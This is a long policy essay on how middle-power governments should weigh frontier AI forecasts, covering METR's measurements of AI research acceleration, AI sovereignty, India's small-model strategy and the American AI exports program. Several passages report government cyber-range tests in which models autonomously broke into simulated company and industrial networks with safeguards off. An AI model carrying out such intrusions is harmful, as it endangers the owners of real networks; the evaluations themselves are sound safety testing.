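Sceptics have a respectable argument. They say that the people who announce rapid progress profit from being believed, that gains at the frontier are slowing, and that outsiders cannot check what the companies say about their own models. If all three premises hold, a government would be sensible to plan for AI roughly as it is now.

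Amodei and Hassabis plainly have a commercial interest in the technology they make forecasts about. In the same speeches, Amodei announced an office in Bengaluru and a partnership with the technology firm Infosys, and Hassabis promoted a deal to distribute Google's Gemini models through the Indian conglomerate Reliance. Governments should therefore want better evidence than a supplier's own claims.

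But a company with a motive to exaggerate may still be telling the truth, and companies sometimes have a motive to understate. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

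The factor mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A company that wants customers will talk up its models, but it may prefer a lower number when reporting on its own safety limits. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that a government would sometimes judge less accurately if it discounted every company statement as hype.

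The evidence from 2026 goes strongly against the second premise, that progress is slowing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

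The figure depends on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Even 1.1 is a slight acceleration, and a plateau would require a number well below one.

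METR measured well-specified tasks with a clear right answer, such as repairing a program until it passes a set of tests, rather than tasks like deciding which program a health ministry needs. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

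The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability show the same trend. The institute builds simulated computer networks, which it calls ranges, and tests whether a model can break in and complete a long attack without human help.

| Range | What it simulates | Models that solved it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts and later in 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, in 3 of 10 |
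| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planned way in | GPT-6 Astra, in every completed run; GPT-6.2 Astra, in 12 of 12 |

In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range the AI Security Institute's staff had built, using routes the staff had not planned, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. The attempt counts for the two easier ranges come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

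Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that made the task easier. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to conclude that a customer could use the public version to break into a bank's network. They matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran without safeguards and made no progress.

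The security firm Irregular also found large gains in its own tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On easy ones it rose from 14 to 63 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

A delegate who said in February that frontier AI was levelling off was wrong, at least about hacking and well-specified technical work. That was an easier mistake to make before November 2026, when METR published its measurement dating the acceleration from October 2025, four months before the summit. The sceptics have a stronger case about adoption. According to The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026), Amodei himself acknowledged in New Delhi that businesses were slow to integrate even advanced models. An official who judges AI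 by what has changed in local offices will see much less progress than one who reads test results.

The third premise is half right. Outsiders can now check a good deal. The institute's staff ran OpenAI's models on their own test ranges with safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

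The companies set the terms for all of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in outline. It adds that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. A minister in Nairobi who reads the published version therefore has to trust METR's judgement about evidence the minister can't see, though this is much better than having to trust the company selling the AI.

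If a government cannot verify a forecast of superintelligence by 2028, it should be uncertain about the forecast and make some provision for its being correct. Planning only for AI much like today's, as the sceptics advise, requires confidence that the forecast is wrong. It is harder to decide how much to spend on the possibility, and a finance ministry that cannot pay for enough teachers might reasonably spend very little.

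### Two explanations for the doubt

Leicht and Ball agree that most governments underestimate frontier AI but explain it differently. Leicht attributes it to distrust of the sellers' motives. He thinks middle powers would say that the companies want customers for an expensive product, and that the American government wants countries to depend on American technology to gain market share and leverage. They feel free to refuse to buy because they believe buyers have more bargaining power. Leicht considers the suspicion understandable but thinks it has led them to the wrong conclusion about the technology.

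Ball doubts that money is the main reason. In Hyperdimensional's *The Moving and the Still*, he describes officials who fully understand the claims about superintelligence but "actively" choose to deny their importance. One motive he gives is that the claims, if true, could overturn their countries' plans and way of life, and denial is an early response to that kind of news. He also thinks that elites in much of the world regard AGI as an American idea that serves American power. Rejecting it shifts attention from large data centres and advanced chips, where the United States is strong, to small models and local uses, where many countries feel confident.

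Some public evidence supports Ball's second motive. In New Delhi, French president Emmanuel Macron praised India for choosing to build small models that run on smartphones. IAPS reports that he said Europe and India "chose independence, and both were right". He was defending small models as a way to be free of others, whether or not they were as good as the largest ones.

The charge of denial is much weaker. Ball quotes no official, and he himself wrote the defiant speech he attributes to them ("We don't need them, and we don't need you"). The theory is also hard to disprove, because an official in denial would say the same things at a conference as one who has studied the evidence and expects a plateau. Both writers start from the belief that the companies are broadly right, so they look outside the evidence for the cause of officials' doubt. Some officials may simply have been unpersuaded,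 since in February 2026 the forecasts were vague and most of the independent measurements were still to come.

If governments doubt the message because the messenger is selling something, hearing it from a tester with nothing to sell should change their minds. If they doubt it because they want to escape American dominance, better evidence about American models should make little difference, or even strengthen that wish. In that case, doubt should also be weakest in the countries that worry least about dependence, and Leicht puts Japan and South Korea in that group.

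### Claude Mythos Preview and official assessments

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, which found cyber capabilities of a kind governments already feared. A second company's model, GPT-5.5, soon matched the result. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's conclusion that the gains were not limited to a single model family, which made it hard to dismiss the Mythos result as a fluke or as publicity for Anthropic.

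By June, official language had changed. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that models that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were "months – not years – away" (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, 2026). The officials called for urgent action (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, 2026). Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their cybersecurity because of leaps in AI models.

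Unlike the summit declarations, the warning was about a specific ability and included a rough date, so readers can compare it with later events. Just over five months later, two models compromised a well-secured simulated network without help. The simulation had no defenders, so the result falls short of what the agencies predicted, but it is much closer to their prediction than a reader of the New Delhi Declaration would have expected.

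The United States was one of the five countries behind the warning, four months after Kratsios had complained about "speculative risks". This may not have been a change of mind, since Kratsios speaks for the White House on technology policy, while the warning came from security officials whose job is to look for threats. A government can also consider AI-assisted hacking urgent and still reject global rules for AI. Still, by the middle of 2026, the United States and four allies without frontier developers had publicly stated the same judgement of what the models would soon be able to do in hacking.

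Test results for Mythos seem to have been enough to convince five intelligence services. Leicht had expected reports of new capabilities to confirm what believers and sceptics already thought, and only real effects, such as accidents or economic disruption, to change minds. But intelligence services are probably the easiest audience to convince, because they have a professional interest in hacking and technical staff who can understand such results.

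They are also a poor test of Ball's theory, because governments that share intelligence with Washington have less reason to see American claims as a tool of domination. India would be a much better test. The warning also doesn't show what any of the five governments thinks about AGI, because a model can be very good at breaking into networks and still be far from matching people at everything else.

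### Governments with testers of their own

Britain is generally considered to have no frontier developer of its own, but it is unusual in that its officials can check Altman's claims with their own tests. The AI Security Institute built its harder cyber ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their networks, so the people measuring the threat work with those responding to it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the December results.

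The arrangement depends on access, which most of the companies were slow to grant after promising it at Bletchley Park. The December results cover only OpenAI's models, although the institute expects to test other companies' models later. Other governments may be able to get similar cooperation if they ask. In New Delhi, Amodei offered to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks.

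Testing what a model can do today is also much easier than predicting what the next one will do. The institute's staff probably know as much about the hacking abilities of frontier models as anyone in government, yet they had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

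## Whether national strength depends on the best models or on wide use

Even a government that accepts every test result from 2026 still has to decide how much its country needs the best models. The American government treats leadership at the frontier as a national goal. Many officials in middle powers, above all in India, think a country gets most of AI's value by using it widely, and that cheap models are good enough for nearly all of that use. American officials want wide use too, so the disagreement is over whether wide use is enough, which is a narrower question than the speeches suggest.

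### What the race is supposed to win

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio set out the Trump administration's case that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They compared the competition over AI to the space race.

An ecosystem includes more than models. Kratsios explained the idea a week after the plan came out, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), an interview at a Washington think tank. During Trump's first term, he tried to persuade foreign ministers to replace equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and found that many would not buy the Western alternative. He expected governments to feed tax and health records into AI models, and thought it would be "a huge problem"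 if those models were not American. On this account, the United States wins by having the most customers. The space race comparison fits this poorly, because a health ministry that buys an American model in 2026 can, with some trouble, switch to another country's in 2028.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) makes an argument that depends more directly on the frontier. It calls for the United States to lead in technologies whose effects on security are still uncertain, so that no breakthrough catches the country by surprise. Its first example is AI that approaches or achieves AGI. The argument holds even if AGI is unlikely, provided that coming second would be very damaging. It is also the strongest American argument for having the best model, since last year's model doesn't protect against a surprise at the frontier. But it is useful only to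 a country that can reach the frontier, so it gives a Canadian or Indian minister a reason to worry but no course of action.

The economic case for AI depends less on having the most advanced models than talk of a race implies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers considers whether AI could separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and collects forecasts of how much AI will raise the level of GDP. The economist Daron Acemoglu forecasts 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years for the United States, Goldman Sachs forecasts 7 percent for the world, and the highest forecast reaches 45 percent. The council thinks recent AI investment has seemingly ruled out the lowest few, because it raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. That doesn't follow, because the low forecasts are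 about what AI will contribute once people are using it, and building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds a good use for it.

The council also leaves AGI mostly out of its analysis, although it cites an estimate that AI able to do all human work would make economies grow by 45 percent a year. So its case for American leadership is about more ordinary AI, where being a year behind probably does the least harm.

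### Who pays for American leadership

Private companies pay for most American AI development. American investment in information-processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 28 percent in the first half of 2025, up from 5.5 percent in 2024. It makes up a quarter of all investment in the country. Training xAI's Grok 4 model cost about $490 million. The federal government helps mainly by cutting taxes and speeding up permits. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment at once.

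Direct federal spending is much smaller. According to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that more than fifteen agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in science. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by 27 August the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. The administration had chosen sites and opened funding competitions, but the public record showed no data centres finished or megawatts delivered as a result of the plan. So far, the plan has contributed little to the companies' building boom.

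### American support for adoption

*America's AI Action Plan* describes slow adoption, especially in large organisations and in fields such as health care, as the main obstacle to AI's benefits, and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. A summary of the plan on the government's AI website says more bluntly, "Ultimately, it is the uses of technology that create economic growth", a view Indian economists would probably share.

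The United States can aim for both the best models and wide use because investors are paying to develop frontier models. India's finance minister would have to take the money from other public spending. This difference in funding explains much of what can look like a disagreement about which matters more to national strength.

American policy is also less settled than its slogans suggest. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the president's new "super intelligence" task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

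### India's programme

The Indian government's most detailed case for wide use is *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey of January 2026. Its main argument is that catching up at the frontier would involve "prohibitive fiscal costs". Frontier models need capital, chips, electricity and water, all of which are scarce in India, and export restrictions make the most advanced processors harder to get. The chapter recommends small models, each built for a particular sector and able to run on a phone or an ordinary computer, so that start-ups, universities and public agencies can all build them.

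Their examples include clinics in southern India that use AI with thermal imaging to screen for breast cancer, and health workers in eastern India who take portable devices for detecting oral cancer to outreach camps. In Bengaluru, software looks for leaks in the water supply, and in the Himalayas, sensors and machine-learning models warn of landslides. These uses probably wouldn't benefit from a model's ability to break into a corporate network.

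The economists add that a latecomer can learn from others' mistakes. They think the early leaders have locked themselves into high energy use, fast-growing financial commitments and uncertain revenue. They may be right about the finances, but the risk falls more on the companies' shareholders than on the countries that host them, because the data centres and engineers would still be in the United States after a crash.

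India's main public programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged fourteen times as much for infrastructure in India. The mission still funds Indian-built models, along with shared computing and applications. The ministry's economists say in a footnote that building models will produce know-how that is useful elsewhere.

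They also see risks in using AI. Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path* quotes their warning that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all". They worry that companies could automate office work faster than India can create other jobs, and want the government to pace adoption accordingly. Here the American administration, with its "try-first" culture, is keener on rapid use than India's government, although India's is the one best known for championing use.

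Some middle powers are less frugal than India. The United Arab Emirates ranks first of ten and India last in the Council of Economic Advisers' chart of announced AI spending by governments and sovereign wealth funds. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund has set up an AI company, Humain, with a $10 billion venture fund. These are announcements, and some are targets for future years, but they suggest that governments with money to spend are harder to persuade that small models are enough.

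### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the main scholarly case for wide use. In a 2024 book, he asks why technological revolutions help some great powers overtake others. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, explains that Ding attributes long-run growth to the spread of a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, across many sectors. The usual explanation is the theory of leading sectors, in which a country pulls ahead by dominating a few new industries early and taking the profits.

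Ding's evidence is case studies of past industrial revolutions and statistical analysis. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing through its factories. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips but adopted computers across its economy more slowly than the United States did. Ding emphasises institutions that help a whole economy absorb new methods, according to *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a summary by his own faculty, the Elliott School.

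For a middle power, the argument has three premises:

1. Countries become richer and stronger mainly by using a general-purpose technology widely, whoever invented it.
2. Cheap and open models follow the best ones closely.
3. A country that waits can buy the models and chips it needs later.

If all three are true, a country without a frontier developer loses little by leaving the race to others. Ding's work supports only the claim about use. Ding set out to explain shifts in economic power among the largest states, not to show that a country could safely depend on foreign suppliers. Daniel Drezner's review of the book, in the collection *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), is titled "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". The theory deals more with how societies absorb technology than with what happens when a supplier can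 switch it off.

### When a good-enough model is enough

Whether a country can manage with a weaker model depends on whether its people are competing with users of a better one. An AI tutor helps a child in Jakarta just as much if children in Boston have a better one, and a hospital in Lucknow that detects cancers earlier saves the same number of lives whatever hospitals elsewhere do. The Indian economists' argument is strong for most public services, because they don't involve this kind of competition.

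Cyber defence is different because the defender has to keep up with the attacker, and military advantage raises the same problem. A bank whose software finds 90 percent of the holes in its network is in trouble if a criminal's software finds the rest. Temporary access to the best model might be enough if it comes before attackers get a model of similar strength, but a defender that doesn't own the model depends on someone else to grant that access.

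Export industries are in a similar position, and this is the most awkward objection for India. Indian technology firms make their money from office and software work for foreign clients, and the Economic Survey warns that clients may no longer need them for much of it. If a client can give that work to a frontier model, an Indian firm with a small model that runs on a phone has little to offer. The ministry answers that the industry must evolve to take advantage of AI, which is true, but it may have to use American models to do so.

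### How closely cheap models follow

The White House's own economists provide some of the best evidence that other countries' models are close to the frontier. They cite a November 2025 Microsoft report that found only seven countries with a model among the top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Israel came last of the seven, and its best model was 11 months behind the American frontier. The economists also report that the price per token, the small unit of text developers charge for, has been falling by a factor of at least nine a year, and by as much as 900 for some models.

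The gap could widen. A common way to catch up is distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Winter-Levy and his co-authors describe a future in which companies learn to prevent distillation, keep their methods secret, and get most of their gains from large amounts of compute. The best models would then be very hard to copy.

Britain's experience in the nineteenth century gives some reason to doubt that secrecy will last. Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of much machinery until 1843, but American manufacturers learned British methods anyway. Companies can protect a model's parameters better than Britain could protect what its workers knew, but competitors can still use distillation to learn from the answers that paying customers receive. This will be hard to prevent if the United States government wants the whole world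 to use American models.

Chatham House points out that a middle power relying on open models from DeepSeek or Meta may still have a dependence problem. The developer can't take back a model that a government has already downloaded, but it can decline to publish the next one. American views on open models are mixed. The Action Plan credited them with "geostrategic value" in 2025. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that they are missing from the fifteen critical technologies in the August 2026 strategy, though a list of broad fields might not mention them anyway. According to the Wilson Center, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly called open models inherently unsafe, while Nvidia and other companies have formed an alliance to support them.

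### The frontier premium in practice

The frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and open or cheap ones, is mainly a gap in ability. Its size depends on the task, so no single figure measures it, but the Council of Economic Advisers reports two trends that allow a rough calculation. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every seven months for six years, and prices have fallen ninefold a year, at the slow end of the published range.

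| Lag behind the frontier | Best model's tasks are longer by a factor of (doubling every 7 months) | The same, if doubling takes 3.5 months | Older standard is cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 11 months | 3.0 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

With a lag of 11 months, for example, the factor is 2 to the power of 11/7, or about 3. The third column shows what would happen if task length grew twice as fast, a speed-up METR found in Anthropic's scores on a different index. The price column assumes that each new leading model costs about as much as the last and that the fall in prices applies to work of the same quality. These figures are approximate, but they show why a lag that seems harmless can become serious when progress speeds up.

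Marland, the invented country with no frontier developer, has a tax office that receives 50 million letters a year and wants to use AI to send each one to the right desk. If the best model did this for two cents a letter, it would cost $1 million a year. A model as good as the best one from 11 months ago would then cost about $133,000. If both sent 99 letters in 100 to the right desk, the tax office would save nearly $870,000 a year by using the cheaper model, with no loss of accuracy. The best model can also work on much longer tasks, but sorting letters doesn't require this.

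Marland's electricity company wants to find the holes in its network before an attacker does. The AI Security Institute's hardest test is a guide to which models could help. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model in June 2026, never broke in, but about half a year later GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run. A model that only matched GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the way in, even if it had been free.

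The older model might still find simpler faults, which most real attackers probably use. But the example shows that a government can't apply one figure for the frontier premium to every ministry. Marland should buy the cheap model for nearly all its letters and try very hard to get the best one for its power grid.

### Whether latecomers can buy what they need

Indian economists have found evidence that a latecomer cannot simply buy compute when it needs it. They simulated the expansion of Indian data centres over forty quarters, with operators competing for loans, grid connections and GPUs, the chips that run most AI. In the baseline, demand grew by 24 percent a year and India accounted for 4 percent of world demand for GPUs. Operators first had trouble borrowing, but once their revenues had grown, the lasting obstacle was the supply of GPUs.

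Cheaper finance did not solve the problem. In another run, the economists lowered the returns that investors required, raised India's share of demand to 6 percent and let domestic demand grow by 32 percent a year. More projects got far enough to order chips, but they then had to wait for them. When foreign demand instead grew at nearly twice the baseline pace, higher chip prices also made banks more reluctant to lend.

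The ministry calls this a stress test rather than a forecast. Its economists built uncertain chip deliveries into the model, so the shortages partly result from their assumptions. Those assumptions are reasonable, however. The economists note that OpenAI has signed deals with two of the three major makers of high-bandwidth memory for 40 percent of the world's supply of memory chips.

The ministry concludes that India should prefer small models, which need fewer scarce chips. That is sensible as long as small models remain good enough. If they don't, a government that relied on them will struggle to switch to larger ones, because it will be competing with everyone else for scarce GPUs and its new power stations will take years to build. The simulation assumes three years for extra grid capacity.

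RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is gloomier, arguing that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow as AI advances. It predicts that the leading powers will struggle too, because they depend on outside resources and have trouble adopting AI themselves, which will make it hard to turn AI into dominance. In June 2026, the American government ordered that foreign users be cut off from Anthropic's best models. It later reversed the order, but the episode is a more direct warning that foreign buyers may be refused access even when they are willing to pay.

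### Evidence on adoption and productivity

A country can use AI heavily without having a frontier developer of its own. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that Israel and Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person, and that the United States accounted for only 19 percent of ChatGPT's web traffic in November 2025. But use depends heavily on income. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, partly because many people there lack electricity. These figures count visits and conversations without separating important uses from trivial ones.

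Estimates of business use vary so much that comparing countries is risky. According to the Census Bureau, about 10 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025. The payments company Ramp found that 45 percent of businesses had a paid AI subscription. Another survey found that 78 percent of organisations used AI in 2024. The Census Bureau asks only about producing goods or services, while the broader surveys count any use of AI. McKinsey's 2025 survey of 1,993 firms found that 88 percent used AI in at least one business function, but only 7 percent of those users had fully deployed it.

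Productivity figures are even less help in deciding between the two views. The council compares members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, with the G7. The members' economies grew by an average of 2.5 percent between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against 1.1 percent for the G7. But Pax Silica includes countries as different as Japan and Qatar, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from oil, population or other causes of growth. The council itself warns that productivity responds late, and that much of the gain of the 1990s came from technology businesses had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

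The Indian finance ministry's economists tried a more careful test on American data from March 2016 to July 2025. Allowing for wages, output and interest rates, they compared how employment in professional, business and information services moved with economic growth before and after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. Growth in output brought fewer new jobs in these services after that date, while the rest of the private sector showed almost no such change. This is what one would expect if AI were letting offices do more with the same staff. But the economists say they have not shown that AI was the cause, and another obvious explanation is that technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

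## AI sovereignty: three meanings of one word

A country that relies on using AI widely rather than building the best AI has to decide how much of the technology it needs to control. Politicians call this control "AI sovereignty". Indian, French and American leaders all endorsed it in New Delhi in February 2026, but researchers at IAPS noticed that they meant different things by it. Few politicians would oppose sovereignty, so the leaders' use of the same word hid their disagreement about what a government must control.

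### What each government meant

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision for AI, known by the acronym MANAV, has a "National Sovereignty" principle that includes the line "Data belongs to those who generate it". India also launched domestically developed models at the summit, and IAPS summarizes what India means by sovereignty as domestic capability built from the ground up.

Keeping data at home and building AI capability at home are separate goals. A hospital in Chennai could keep every scan on an Indian server and still use an American model to analyse them. Modi's line is also ambiguous, because patients generate medical data, and a state that claims the data for the nation hasn't given it to them. In practice, India is less strict about sovereignty than its slogans suggest. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes India's strategy as pragmatic, because the government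 is using its existing digital systems to offer services in 22 languages rather than trying to build a wholly independent AI stack.

For Macron, sovereignty meant independence from concentrated foreign power. He called India's small models a "deliberate sovereign choice" and presented European investment in large language models as a counterweight to foreign firms. Arthur Mensch also complained in New Delhi about the concentration of AI power in a few American companies, with which his own company, Mistral, competes. An Indian ministry that bought a model from Mistral would rely less on those American companies, as Macron wants, but it would be no closer to having an Indian model.

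Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He said "the gold standard in AI is made in America". He argued that countries should adopt American AI quickly and keep the infrastructure, data and models within their borders while their own companies develop alternatives. He summed up the offer as "They build it; it's yours."

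So a country could be sovereign in the American sense without having built any of the technology. In the Indian sense, it would need to have made at least part of it, and in the French sense, it would need to not depend on any one powerful supplier.

### The American offer

Donald Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Companies form consortia, and each consortium offers a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security, and applications. The Commerce Department selects the packages it considers in the American national interest, and American diplomats offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu". Buyers don't have to take all five layers.

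The company leading a consortium must be American and have no foreign parent. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American, though officials can make exceptions. Americans should also own at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model, but an open-weight model from elsewhere can qualify if an American company deploys, adapts and supports it. A French open-weight model could be part of a package, but a Chinese one could not, because the rules exclude developers from "countries of concern".

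Selected consortia can get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The rules guarantee neither a licence nor a loan.

Kratsios also announced a National Champions Initiative so that no country would have to choose between the American stack and its own AI industry, but the rules are narrower than that aim suggests. Foreign companies can normally supply data services, security or applications. A foreign company can supply most of the hardware or the model only in "exceptional cases", as a "National Champion Enterprise", and only in packages for its home country. The commerce secretary must first find that this serves the American national interest.

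An Indian developer such as Sarvam could thus provide the model in an American package for India. It could do so in a package for Indonesia only if it published the model's weights and an American company handled the deployment. That might help Sarvam at home, but it offers little to a company that hopes to pay for its next model with foreign sales.

Kratsios listed four American agencies with new AI programmes to help developing countries pay: the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), the Export-Import Bank, the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation. The Treasury is also launching a fund at the World Bank, and the White House mentions further financing from the State Department and the Small Business Administration.

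The sums are modest by the industry's standards. IFP, a Washington think tank that supports the programme, estimates that the DFC and the Export-Import Bank together have about $305 billion over six years, or roughly $51 billion a year. By comparison, IFP cites an expected $650 billion of AI investment by the largest American cloud companies in 2026. The two agencies must also finance transport, energy and other projects, and the Export-Import Bank's leaders have signalled that up to $100 billion could go to energy and critical minerals.

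The last part of the offer is the Tech Prosperity Corps, a new branch of the American volunteer agency, the Peace Corps. Its volunteers are to help people use American AI in farming, schools and clinics. The Peace Corps (2026) will send them only to countries that host its volunteers and take part in the export programme. According to its *American Technology to Power Prosperity*, the agency will identify placements as countries begin to buy. Some volunteers will also help online for 5 to 15 hours a week.

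### What has come of it

The programme started slowly. The Commerce Department missed an October 2025 deadline for inviting proposals, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes a delayed rollout "sometimes marred by confusion". Companies submitted 78 applications in the first round, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department had intended to decide on each application within 60 days of judging it complete, but it named the first 33 consortia only on 16 November, four and a half months after the round closed.

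*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that applications were to open on 30 November for a second phase, in which companies can form a consortium around a single deal and need only cover the layers it requires. By then the programme had been renamed the American SI Exports Program, because a presidential order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new label also covers ordinary AI, so it doesn't indicate that a system far exceeds human abilities.

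The administration does not seem to have announced any completed sale under the programme by early December 2026. It is also unclear how much a buyer would own. Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud, so a foreign ministry that bought it would apparently be renting a service. Under the rules, each consortium is asked to explain who will own and operate its package, but the buyer doesn't have to own any of it, which is hard to reconcile with "it's yours".

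The largest recent agreement is with Qatar, though the Commerce Department (2026) did not describe it as part of the programme. On 23 November the department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will operate. American officials will monitor compliance with security rules, including those on who may use the chips remotely.

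Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme as "a vehicle for green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". They have reason to worry, since according to IFP, American companies already accounted for more than half of the investment value of AI data centres built outside the United States in 2025, before the programme had selected anyone.

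### A national data centre, layer by layer

Suppose a country called Marland opens a national data centre. The chips are American, and an American cloud company runs the machines. Marland's universities have adapted an American open-weight model to the local language. The prime minister calls the centre sovereign.

| Layer | Who could stop the service | Who could read the data | Who could change the model |
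|---|---|---|---|
| Site and electricity | Marland | Nobody | Nobody |
| Chips | Nobody at once, but Washington could block replacements | Nobody, unless the hardware has a hidden weakness | Nobody |
| Cloud operation | The operator, or Washington by ordering it to | The operator, unless encryption prevents it | The operator, though Marland could detect it |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, if Marland keeps its own copy | Nobody | Marland's engineers |

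The chips are hard to take back. IFP argues that a seller loses sight and control of chips once they cross a border, so it prefers cloud services for countries that are not close American allies. But Marland will need replacements and, in a few years, better chips. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), allows the commerce secretary to add other countries after consulting one other senior official. Buyers may get little warning, since the bureau filed this rule for public inspection only three days before it took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote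 Access* (2026).

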